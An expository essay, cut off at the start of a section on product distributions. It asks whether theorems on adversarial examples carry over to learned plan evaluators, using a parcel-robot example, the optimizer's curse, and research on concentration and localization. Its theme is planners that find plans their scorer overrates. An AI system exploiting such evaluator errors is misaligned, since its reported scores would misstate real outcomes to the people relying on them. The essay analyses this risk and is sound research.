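# Do the theorems on adversarial examples apply to plans and the models that score them?

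## The inference from fooled classifiers to fooled plan evaluators

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has found by searching for a machine-learning model's mistakes. The best-known ones are images. An image classifier, a program that sorts photographs by what they show, can be right about nearly all of them and still misclassify a copy with slightly altered pixels. In 2018 several groups of researchers proved that, under stated conditions, every classifier on a high-dimensional space errs on almost any ordinary input or on one close to it, which makes such failures look unavoidable.

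Some machine-learning systems choose a plan by scoring the possible plans with a learned model and carrying out the one that scores best. The theorems suggest a worry about these systems. If every learned classifier has inputs that fool it, perhaps every learned scoring model rates some disastrous plan above all the good ones, and a system that searches for high scores will eventually find it. The theorems bear directly on only the first of these claims, the one about classifiers.

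### The terms, with a delivery robot as the example

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a very simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white, making each one lighter or darker depending on which pushed the classifier towards the wrong class. The error rate on these altered digits, which are called adversarial examples, rose to 99%, although people can read digits altered this much easily.

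The jump occurs because this classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the image has *n* pixels, the weights have average size *m*, and each pixel changes by ε in whichever direction does the most damage. The total then changes by ε × *m* × *n*, which grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel's change stays at ε. In a large image, many small changes therefore add up to a large one.

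In the theorems, an adversarial example must be close to an ordinary input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term more broadly in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, to mean any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to an ordinary one.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a town. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the robot considers before carrying it out, here 200 commands, each one of five (forward, left, right, back, wait). The *plan space* is the set of all such plans, roughly 10¹⁴⁰, most of which deliver nothing. The *plan evaluator* is a learned function that gives each plan a score meant to track how well it would turn out. Here it is trained on records of past deliveries to predict the minutes until the parcel arrives, and fewer minutes mean a higher score. The *proposer* is whatever produces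 the candidate plans. It could be a list of ten routes that human couriers use, a generator of random commands, or an optimizer that keeps adjusting a plan to improve its score. The *planner* consists of the proposer, the evaluator, and a rule for choosing among the scored plans, which here is to take the one with the earliest predicted arrival.

A plan is *overvalued* if its score exceeds its true value by at least a stated margin. For example, if the margin is ten minutes, a route is overvalued when the evaluator estimates 20 minutes and the trip takes 35. An overvalued plan is *exploitable* if it also scores higher than the good plans available, so a planner choosing by score would pick it even though it turns out badly.

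Tian, Wen and Li (2026) draw the parallel with images in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. Their planners search for actions using a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The actions correspond to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost of the plan to the classifier's score. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will succeed but it fails when carried out.

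### The inference in five steps

Spelled out, the argument from classifiers to planners runs as follows.

1. Learned classifiers on high-dimensional spaces always have adversarial inputs.
2. A plan evaluator is a learned function on a high-dimensional space, the space of plans.
3. So every plan evaluator has exploitable plans.
4. A planner looks for plans with high scores.
5. So the planner finds an exploitable plan and picks it.

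Step 1 already overstates the mathematics. The theorems rest on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set that is not very small. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) restates the theorems as covering spaces such as the sphere, the ball and the cube, and classifiers that divide the space into a few parts of non-negligible size. Even in these cases, "always" is too strong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove several such theorems in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* but call the title's question "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures distance. Image classifiers are the place to test step 1, because researchers proved the theorems with images in mind and checked them on image classifiers.

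Step 2 is true as a description, but a space of command sequences may not have the geometry that the theorems require. For plans made of independent steps, we can calculate whether it does and how much of step 3 then follows. The word "learned" matters less in step 2 than it seems to. Gilmer and colleagues point out that hand-written rules and human judges have adversarial inputs too, and they treat the whole phenomenon as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its usefulness once people optimize for it. Replacing the robot's evaluator with a dispatcher's rulebook would therefore not remove the worry.

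Whether step 5 holds is an empirical question. Researchers can test it directly with planners that sample action sequences and search a learned world model, because a simulator can carry out the final plan. Results from gradient planners, which follow the slope of the score, and from proposers trained on real trajectories show how much step 5 depends on where the plans come from. Researchers can also test step 5 with language models that propose answers for a learned verifier to rank, where the proposer mostly writes plausible text. Experiments on Go programs bear on step 3 for very strong evaluators, and also on step 5, since researchers trained opponents specifically to beat them. Step 4 looks like the safest of the five, but an agent that chooses which plans to consider may not search for high scores in the sense the argument needs.

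### Existing, winning and turning up

Discussions of fooled evaluators often conflate three claims, each stronger than the last: that an overvalued plan exists, that it outscores every good plan, and that the proposer produces it.

Suppose the robot's best route goes over a bridge and takes 30 minutes, and the evaluator predicts 31. A route through the market takes 55 minutes, and the evaluator predicts 40. The market route is overvalued by 15 minutes, but this does no harm because the bridge still looks faster. A third route runs through an underpass with a locked gate halfway, so the robot would have to turn back and would need 90 minutes. The evaluator learned from records made while the gate was open, and it predicts 22. That plan is exploitable because it looks faster than the bridge. Whether the robot tries it depends on the proposer. Ten routes copied from couriers who know about the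 gate will not include the underpass, but an optimizer that keeps adjusting commands to lower the predicted time may well find it.

A line of algebra shows how large an error a bad plan needs. Write *V* for true value and *S* for score, *b* for the bad plan and *g* for the good plan with the highest score. The bad plan wins only if *S*(*b*) > *S*(*g*). Subtracting *V*(*b*) from both sides gives

*S*(*b*) − *V*(*b*) > [*V*(*g*) − *V*(*b*)] + [*S*(*g*) − *V*(*g*)].

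For the bad plan to win, the evaluator must overvalue it by more than the true gap between the two plans plus any amount by which it overvalues the good one. Here it undervalues the bridge route by one minute, so the 90-minute underpass wins only if the evaluator's error on it exceeds 59 minutes. A 33-minute detour needs an error of just over two. Each extra minute a plan takes therefore adds a minute to the error required, and an evaluator can make many small errors that delay the robot by a few minutes without making any that delay it by an hour. Tian and colleagues identify the same condition in their analysis of planner failures, which begin when the model predicts a lower cost for the best adversarial plan than for the best genuine one.

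A search can miss an exploitable plan even when one exists. Shafahi and colleagues list computational hardness among the ways of escaping their theorems in practice, since an adversarial example may be too hard to find. Tian and colleagues ran a sampling planner on 50 problems in a simulated maze, and its final plan reached the goal in every one, although the same planner's final plans often failed on other tasks. The maze result shows only that this search, with this budget, did not end in an exploitable plan. The plan space may still contain some.

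An older experiment on images better isolates the effect of the proposer. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes would assign to each class with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates candidates at random and keeps those that score best. They ran it in two ways, with the same classifier and scoring rule, and changed only how candidates were generated. Mutating pixels one at a time brought the median confidence across classes to only about 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. Mutating small networks that draw regular patterns brought the median to 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the classifier's confidence on natural photographs. Most of the images from this second method looked to people like abstract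 patterns.

### Two mismatches between the theorems and planning

Under the definition Shafahi and colleagues use, a point drawn from some class has an adversarial example if another point within a distance ε of it receives a different label. This definition starts from a given input and allows only a small change to it, but a planner has no given input and may drop the bridge route for one that no courier ever drove. The taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues runs from changes nobody could notice to an "unconstrained input". Planning belongs at the unconstrained end, as does the search that Nguyen and colleagues ran.

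The planner can move any distance, which makes it more dangerous than the theorems' attacker because it has more places to find an error. Protection against small changes is therefore not enough. An evaluator could score every plan near the bridge route correctly and still be wrong by an hour about the underpass. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) generated images from scratch, with no limit on distance, and fooled classifiers that other researchers had made robust to small perturbations.

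But the same mismatch weakens the theorems as evidence. Their guarantees cover inputs near ordinary ones, and a planner's worst candidates may be far from any ordinary plan. Nearness also means less for plans than for pictures. A faint change to a picture of a 3 leaves it a picture of a 3, so a classifier that changes its label is wrong. Changing one command in a plan of 200, such as replacing a right turn with a left at the first junction, can send the robot into another district. If the predicted arrival time then jumps, the evaluator may be correct.

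The other mismatch concerns the kind of error. Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier that gives each point a label without a confidence level, and they count any wrong label as an error. Gilmer and colleagues call an attack untargeted if any mistake is enough, and targeted if it must produce a particular mistake. A planner needs the equivalent of a targeted error, a score that is too high by enough to beat the bridge.

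The theorems do not establish whether an evaluator will overrate or underrate plans. Suppose an evaluator has only two outputs, "on time" and "late". Shafahi and colleagues state their guarantee for a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. Nearly all of the 10¹⁴⁰ command sequences are late, so a sensible evaluator labels only a tiny fraction of them "on time", and the guarantee applies to that smaller class. Under the guarantee, a typical on-time plan either gets the label "late" or lies close to a plan that does. If that label is a mistake, the evaluator has undervalued a good plan. The robot may then miss a fast route, but this error will never send it to the locked gate. The dangerous error is labeling a late plan "on time", and a theorem about the smaller class does not show that such errors exist.

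Experiments give more reason than the theorems do to worry about the size of errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a stronger digit classifier, it misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Learned scores can therefore be very wrong. But confidence cannot exceed 100%, and many unaltered images score nearly that high, so a fooling image can match them but not clearly outscore them. An evaluator that predicts arrival times has more room to rate a bad plan above the good ones, and the classifier results don't establish how large its errors will be.

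### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score will, on average, get a worse result than the score predicted, even if its evaluator has no adversarial weakness. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in a study of business decisions. When each option's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the option with the highest estimate is still more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

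Suppose every route the robot considers truly takes 30 minutes, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of four minutes. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for up to ten options, and the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* can be used to extend them.

| Routes considered | Expected excess of the top score, in standard deviations | Average prediction for the chosen route (truth: 30 minutes) |
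|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23.8 |
| 100 | about 2.5 | about 20 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 | about 17 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | about 4 |

The excess grows without limit as the number of options, *n*, increases, but it grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. For the robot's entire plan space, that bound is about 25 standard deviations. An excess that large would put the parcel's arrival more than an hour before the robot sets out, which is impossible, so the normal curve shouldn't be trusted that far into its tail.

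Ben-Haim proves that the average disappointment cannot be negative, without assuming a normal curve or equal options. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its disappointment, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference for the best option averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

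In the table, the curse makes the robot's forecast wrong but can't lead it to a worse route, because all the routes take 30 minutes. When the options really differ, the noise can lead to a worse choice, but the chosen option's score becomes less inflated as the gap between the best option and the rest grows. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case after a reader found an error in the simulation. With three routes that truly take 26, 30 and 34 minutes, and the same four-minute noise, the planner picks the fastest 73% of the time, and the chosen route takes on average about 2.2 minutes longer than its score predicts. With routes of 18, 30 and 42 minutes, it picks the fastest 98% of the time, and the average difference falls to about 0.3 minutes.

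Shared errors also reduce the effect. If the evaluator misjudges the robot's top speed, it misjudges every route in a similar way, so the ranking hardly changes. In a two-option example from Smith and Winkler, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. The top score is too high 75% of the time when the errors are independent, but 50% of the time when they coincide, in which case its average error is zero. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate of the option's value. Ben-Haim asks in reply where the necessary probability distributions would come from.

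The curse depends on how many plans the planner compares, how noisy the scores are and how much the plans differ. This reasoning does not involve the dimension of the plan space, so when a planner's results fall short of its predictions, the shortfall is not by itself evidence for the geometry behind the theorems.

Smith and Winkler's illustration of the curse also assumes errors of similar size everywhere, whereas the underpass is a rare, enormous error. For such errors, the useful number is the *base rate of overvaluation*, the probability *p* that a single plan drawn from the proposer, before any selection, is overvalued. With *n* independent draws, the chance that at least one is overvalued is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000 for overvaluation by at least an hour, ten draws include such a plan about 0.1% of the time, 1,000 draws about 10% of the time, and 10,000 draws about 63%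 of the time. The base rate depends on the proposer as much as on the evaluator. It may be zero for the couriers' ten routes, and an optimizer that refines whatever scored well last time can raise it with every round.

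## Images, where the theorems were proved and tested

For images, the space is the set of all possible pictures of a given size, the evaluator is a classifier, and the proposer is an attacker who starts from an ordinary picture and makes small changes. According to step 1 of the inference, such an attacker can always succeed. Shafahi and colleagues prove this under stated conditions, first for points on a sphere and then for pictures made of pixels. The sphere proof takes only a few lines and shows what the data must be like for the conclusion to hold, although real images do not lie on a sphere.

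### The proof on the sphere

The sphere here is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in *n*-dimensional space. The distance between two of its points is the angle between them in radians, so opposite points are π apart. When *n* is large, two random points are almost always about π/2, or 1.57, apart.

The *ε-expansion* of a set of points *A* consists of *A* and every point within a distance ε of it. An isoperimetric inequality is a statement about which sets grow least when they expand. Lévy and Pellegrino proved in 1951 that if a set covers at least half of a sphere's surface, its ε-expansion covers at least as much of the surface as the ε-expansion of a half sphere does. A set of the same size as the half sphere grows faster if it has a ragged edge or is scattered in many pieces.

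How much a half sphere grows depends heavily on the dimension. On an ordinary globe, where *n* = 3, moving the edge of the northern hemisphere 0.1 past the equator raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. With *n* = 1,001, the same move raises it to at least 99.6%. The squares of a point's *n* coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√*n*, and this includes the one that measures height above the equator. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, and a half sphere that grows past the band has taken in almost everything. The exact bound is that the expansion covers a share of at least

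1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2).

Any classifier assigns each class, with at most one exception, to at most half of the sphere. For any class that meets this condition, the points with other labels cover at least half of the sphere, so their expansion covers at least the share above. A point is *safe* if the classifier assigns this class to it and to every point within ε of it. No safe point can lie in the expansion, so the safe points cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

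That is a share of the surface, and the theorem needs a probability. The examples of the class might crowd into the safe part. Let *V* be the peak density of the class relative to a uniform spread, so that *V* = 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and *V* = 1,000 for one spread evenly over a thousandth of it. A region can then hold at most *V* times its share of the sphere. It follows that, with probability at least

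1 − *V* · √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either gets a random example of the class wrong outright or gives a different label to some point within ε of it.

This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, how it was trained or how accurate it is, so the theorem covers every classifier. The argument depends on the data only through *V*.

### How little of the space the data must fill

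Setting the bound to 99% and solving for the distance gives ε² = 2(ln *V* + 4.14)/(*n* − 1). For *n* = 1,001, this gives the following distances.

| Peak density *V* | Share of the sphere that an evenly spread class fills | Distance ε for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of it | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | one thousandth | 0.15 |
| e⁵⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.33 |
| e⁵⁰⁰ | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 1.0 |

Confining a class to a thousandth of the sphere barely protects it. Even when *V* is e⁵⁰, the attacker needs to move a point only about a fifth of the distance between two random points. ε depends on the logarithm of *V* divided by the dimension *n*, so it stays large in high dimensions only if *V* grows exponentially with *n*. The theorem therefore becomes weak only when the data fill an exponentially small part of the space.

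Such a small part of the sphere can still be wide. In 1,001 dimensions, a round cap that extends 0.65 from its center, a little over 37 degrees, covers only about e⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the sphere. Suppose a class fills that cap evenly, and the classifier gives that class's label to the whole half sphere centered on the cap. Every example then lies at least 0.91 from the nearest point with another label, so no smaller change can fool the classifier. For this value of *V*, the theorem guarantees that a change can fool the classifier only once changes of about 1.0 are allowed, so the guarantee is close to the best possible.

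For pictures, Shafahi and colleagues scale every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, which makes an image with *n* pixel values a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. They measure distance in the ordinary Euclidean way, and *U* is the peak density of the class. The probability that a random example is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is then at least

1 − *U* · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has a misprint, 2π in the exponent, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects from the proof. The dimension *n* does not appear in the formula, but the cube's diagonal is √*n*, so a fixed distance becomes smaller relative to the cube as images grow. With *U* = 1, a 99% guarantee needs ε of about 0.95. For a gray image with a million pixels, that is a change of about 0.001 per pixel, a quarter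 of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

The guarantee is much weaker if the limit applies to each pixel separately. The formula stays the same, but ε is now the most that any one pixel may change, and 0.95 is almost the whole range from black to white. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve this much, because some sets in the cube expand about that slowly. Another version of the theorem covers a limit on the number of pixels the attacker may change, which is the kind of distance that suits sequences of commands.

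### A changed label and a wrong label

In the sphere theorem, a nearby point with a different label counts as an adversarial example even if that label is correct. Suppose the equator divides a sphere in 1,001 dimensions into two classes, and a classifier labels every point correctly. About 99% of the points lie within 0.1 of the equator, so an attacker can move almost any point a short distance into the other class. Almost every point therefore has an adversarial example by this definition, although the classifier never makes a mistake.

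*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a nearby point is adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it. A perfect classifier therefore has no adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the choice of definition makes little difference for images, provided that small changes don't alter the true class and the classifier is rarely wrong on unaltered images.

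The choice of definition matters a lot for plans, because changing a single command can change the score a plan should get. Only the definition based on wrong labels carries over, and it does so easily. The region where the classifier errs becomes the set of overvalued plans, and the probability of that region becomes the base rate of overvaluation.

Under this definition, the theorem is that if a classifier errs with probability α, the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least the probability of the smallest ε-expansion of any set with probability α. On the 1,001-dimensional sphere, if errors cover one millionth of the surface, at least 99% of all points are within about 0.25 of an error. The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality twice, first to show that the expanded error region covers at least half of the sphere, and then to show that expanding it further brings the coverage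 to at least 99%.

For the robot, this would mean that if the proposer ever produces overvalued plans, and its plans are spread out in the right way, most of its plans are a few changes away from an overvalued one. This would not apply to an evaluator whose base rate of overvalued plans is exactly zero. The nearby overvalued plan might also be harmless, like the route through the market.

Only errors in one direction endanger a planner, whereas the 2018 theorems cover any change of label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to an attacker who wants one particular label. If the classifier assigns that label to a share *V*₀ of the cube, the attacker needs at most about √(ln(1/*V*₀)/π) of extra distance. For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, the extra distance is about 1.5, which is negligible for a large image. Their experiments are qualitatively consistent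 with this, since the extra change needed to force a chosen label shrank as image resolution rose on all three datasets.

This result requires *V*₀ to stay above some fixed value as the dimension grows. Labels such as "pizza" and "macarons" plausibly meet that condition, but "on time" does not, because the fraction of command sequences that deliver the parcel on time shrinks roughly exponentially as the sequences get longer. If *V*₀ shrinks that fast, the extra distance grows in proportion to √*n*, as fast as the cube's diagonal, and the attacker's advantage disappears. The extended theorem therefore does not show that a late plan usually has a neighbor that the evaluator wrongly labels "on time".

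### Measuring how far errors reach

Researchers can measure whether real images are spread out enough for the theorems to matter. Mahloujifar and colleagues ask how few images could be vulnerable, given a classifier's error rate. If a classifier errs on 5% of images, its errors form a region that holds 5% of the data, and every image within ε of that region is vulnerable. If the data have strong concentration of measure, nearly all images lie within ε of any such region. If few images lie within ε of some such region, geometry alone does not rule out a robust classifier.

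Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, and nobody can check every possible region. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore work with samples and with simple shapes. When the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, they proceed in this order:

1. Rank the training images by how close their neighbors are, and keep the most tightly packed ones.
2. Group these into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
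3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, adjusting the boxes until the region holds the required share of images.
4. Count how many images that played no part in steps 1 to 3 fall inside the region, and how many fall within ε of it.

The researchers use boxes because an error close to a dense cluster endangers the whole cluster, so errors do the least harm in the sparse space between clusters. For Euclidean distance, they build the region from balls instead. They prove that with either shape, the best region approaches the true minimum as the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together, although their search may not find that region.

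They applied the method to two collections of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains color photographs in ten classes. The table compares the regions they found with classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

| Images and permitted change | Region found: errors, then images within reach | Trained classifier: errors, then successful attacks |
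|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 0.3 per pixel | 1.35%, then 8.28% | 1.20%, then 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 1.08%, then 2.12% | 1.00%, then 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel | 14.22%, then 29.21% | 12.70%, then 52.96% |

When the change to each pixel of the digits is capped, the trained classifier comes close to the estimated limit. In the other two rows it falls well short, and concentration of measure cannot explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 estimate is even more favorable at a lower error rate, where one region holding 5.94% of the test images covered only 18.13% of them once expanded by the allowed change.

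A better search can only find regions that reach fewer images. Two years later, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), part of the same group, found such regions in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by replacing the boxes with half spaces. A half space is everything on one side of a flat cut. For some bell-shaped distributions, half spaces are provably the slowest-growing sets, and a simple formula gives the distance from any image to a half space. The change raised the estimated share of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier could in principle keep safe at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not the main cause of adversarial examples, at least on the image collections they tested.

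These estimates treat every region of the right size as a possible set of errors, even if a classifier is unlikely to err there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also accounts for how uncertain people are about each CIFAR-10 image, and claims a more accurate limit than concentration alone gives. A few of the images with the highest uncertainty were mislabeled in the dataset.

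This shows only that a harmless error region exists. Training a classifier whose errors fall in that region may be much harder, and neither Mahloujifar and colleagues nor Prescott and colleagues address that problem.

None of these studies measured plans, and it is not clear that anyone has. The same method would work, since it needs only a sample of plans from the proposer and a distance, such as the number of commands in which two plans differ. The result would depend on the proposer as much as on the plan space. If the couriers' ten routes differ from one another in at least 50 commands, then no other route lies within 20 commands of an error on one of them, and the theorem does not apply. A generator of random commands spreads its plans through the whole space, so the reach of errors can be calculated.

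### When a robust classifier can exist

The sphere theorem does not apply when a class fills an exponentially small part of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier is possible only in that case. They call such data "concentrated", which can be confusing because concentration of measure is the property that makes robustness impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a better word, "localized".

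Pal and colleagues consider data in an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1. They call a classifier robust if it errs on at most a fraction δ of the data, even when an adversary can change each example by up to ε. They prove that if such a classifier exists, at least one class has all but a fraction δ of its examples in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−*n*ε). If the classes are equally common, the same is true of every class, except that a somewhat larger fraction of its examples may lie outside the set.

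The proof reverses the sphere argument. Robustly classified examples must lie more than ε inside the region labeled with their class, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region leaves almost none of its volume. For example, trimming a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of its volume, about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

Localization is necessary but not enough, since two classes might be concentrated in the same small set, where no classifier could tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore also require each class to have a small set of its own, with only a small fraction γ of its examples within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that gives each set's label to every point within ε of it, with some care where these areas overlap, is then wrong or vulnerable on at most δ + γ of the data.

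Pal and colleagues also construct an example on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with its density growing without limit towards that point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The small class has infinite peak density *V*, so the sphere theorem gives no guarantee for that class, and a flat cut between the two classes is a robust classifier. The two theorems are compatible because Shafahi and colleagues assume spread-out data, while Pal and colleagues describe what happens without that assumption.

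Pal and colleagues argue that real images must be localized, because people recognize pictures robustly, and people are a kind of classifier. To look for direct evidence, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators to several resolutions. At each resolution, they measured the volume of the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. They expressed the volume as e^(−λ*n*), so a larger λ means stronger localization.

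The average λ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. A color image of the larger size has 27,648 values, so an average class fills about e^(−80,000) of the cube. Most of this smallness is common to all the seed photographs, but the average class also shrinks relative to a box around the whole collection, from about e^(−0.37*n*) of the box to e^(−0.60*n*). At these volumes, the cube theorem gives no guarantee unless the attacker may change pixels by roughly 0.96 on average, nearly the full range from black to white, whereas actual attacks need changes of around 0.01 or less.

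The measured volumes are somewhat uncertain. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, so the researchers generated about 100 altered copies of each photograph to have enough points to measure a volume. A box around such copies may leave out much of the variation in real photographs. Even if every λ were halved, though, the theorem would still have no force at the distances attackers use. The condition also requires the classes to be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard as generally intractable to test for real images.

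### How training misses a robust classifier

Data that fill little of the space leave room for a robust classifier, but a network trained on them learns nothing about the directions in which they don't vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyzes the consequences for a simple network with one layer of *m* neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the *d* inputs and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's answer is the sign of a fixed combination of these outputs. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them to fit the examples.

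Suppose all the training examples lie on a flat subspace that misses ℓ of the *d* directions. Every example has the value zero in a missing direction, so the weights for that direction don't affect the output on any example, and training leaves them at their random starting values. These weights do affect the output when an attacker moves an input in that direction. With high probability, the slope of the network's output in the missing directions is at least √(*k*ℓ/(2*md*)), where *k* of the network's *m* neurons are active on that input. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are missing, this lower bound is about 0.35, however well the network has learned its task.

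Melamed and colleagues also construct an adversarial example, because a steep slope alone does not prove that one exists. Moving any input from the subspace far enough in a single direction off it flips the network's answer. The direction is the same for every input, and only the length of the step changes. For inputs near the network's decision boundary, that step becomes small relative to the input as the dimension grows. For a network of 100 neurons with 100,000 inputs, the proof requires over 65,000 missing directions. The researchers attribute this large requirement to their method of proof.

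A classifier that ignored the missing directions would be immune to these changes and exactly as accurate on the data. Training does not find it because nothing in the examples favors it. Melamed and colleagues describe two remedies, both of which shrink the leftover weights. One is to start from smaller random weights. The other is L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights that slightly reduces every weight at each training step, including those the examples never affect.

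Their experiments support the explanation for networks the theorem doesn't cover. They trained a three-layer network on points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and another on MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. With smaller starting weights, attacks that moved outside the data's own directions needed larger changes to succeed, while attacks that stayed within those directions worked about as well as before. Leftover weights therefore account for the vulnerability to changes outside the data's directions, and the remedies do little against changes within them.

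Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly on it. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variation lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The plans used to train an evaluator can also vary in fewer directions than the evaluator has inputs. If the robot's horn was off in every recorded delivery, and the records code this as zero, the weight on the horn input keeps its random starting value, and sounding the horn might make the evaluator predict a shorter trip.

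The leftover weights also connect trained networks with a theorem about untrained ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* applies isoperimetry to rotations of the input rather than to the spread of the data. A network with random first-layer weights treats all rotations of an input alike. If its neurons respond symmetrically to positive and negative totals, half of the rotated versions of any input get a positive answer and half get a negative one. By isoperimetry, nearly every version lies close to both kinds, so the original input, which is one of these versions, very likely does too.

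For a network whose first layer reads all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image at once, the theorem gives at least a 99% chance that a change of 3.4% of the image's length flips the answer. This holds for a single fixed image, whether or not real images are localized. But the theorem covers only random weights, and training changes the weights. Melamed and colleagues show that training may leave the weights unchanged in directions in which the data never vary.

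### More pixels and easier attacks

Large photographs are easier to attack than small images of digits, which seems to directly support dimension as the explanation. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging the digit images, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. A 28 by 28 image becomes 56 by 56 or 112 by 112, which adds many dimensions but no new content.

They prove that enlarging the images does not change the fundamental limit relative to the image's norm. If every classifier for the small digits is vulnerable to changes of size ε, then every classifier for digits twice as wide is vulnerable to changes of size 2ε, and the enlarged image also has twice the norm. The extra dimensions increase the peak density *U* by exactly enough to cancel their effect. Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on the larger digits. With adversarial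 training, in which the network learns from attacked images, the size of a successful attack doubled with each doubling of the width, as the theorem predicts. So the ordinary classifiers were easier to fool on larger digits because of how they were trained.

Another comparison used images of nearly equal dimension, digits of 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072). Classifiers were far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class out and lowers its peak density.

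Copying pixels is an artificial way to add dimensions because it doesn't add the detail that a sharper photograph would have. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks of four designs, some with no defense and others with adversarial training or with filters meant to remove an attacker's changes. They looked for the smallest change, measured as the mean squared change per pixel value, that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

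Their attack, which follows the slope of the network's output, reached that rate on every network. For the most robust network at each image size, the change the attack needed fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food photographs, and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures. By the same measure, the change needed for the adversarially trained classifiers of enlarged digits had not fallen.

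Attacks get easier as the dimension rises, as the theorems suggest, but the same pictures also become more localized, so the theorems do not apply to them. The number of inputs to the network may not fully explain the trend. One of the four network designs rescales every picture to 224 by 224, so its own input never grows, yet without any defense the change needed to fool it on food photographs still fell more than sixfold. A sharper picture gave the attacker more pixels to adjust, even though the network received no more. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the interplay of geometry and data or from the way neural networks are built.

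## Plans as sequences of independent steps

Suppose the robot's proposer draws each of a plan's 200 commands independently. Some commands may be more likely than others, and the probabilities may differ from one position to the next. Plans drawn this way follow a *product distribution*. The natural distance between two of them is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which they differ.

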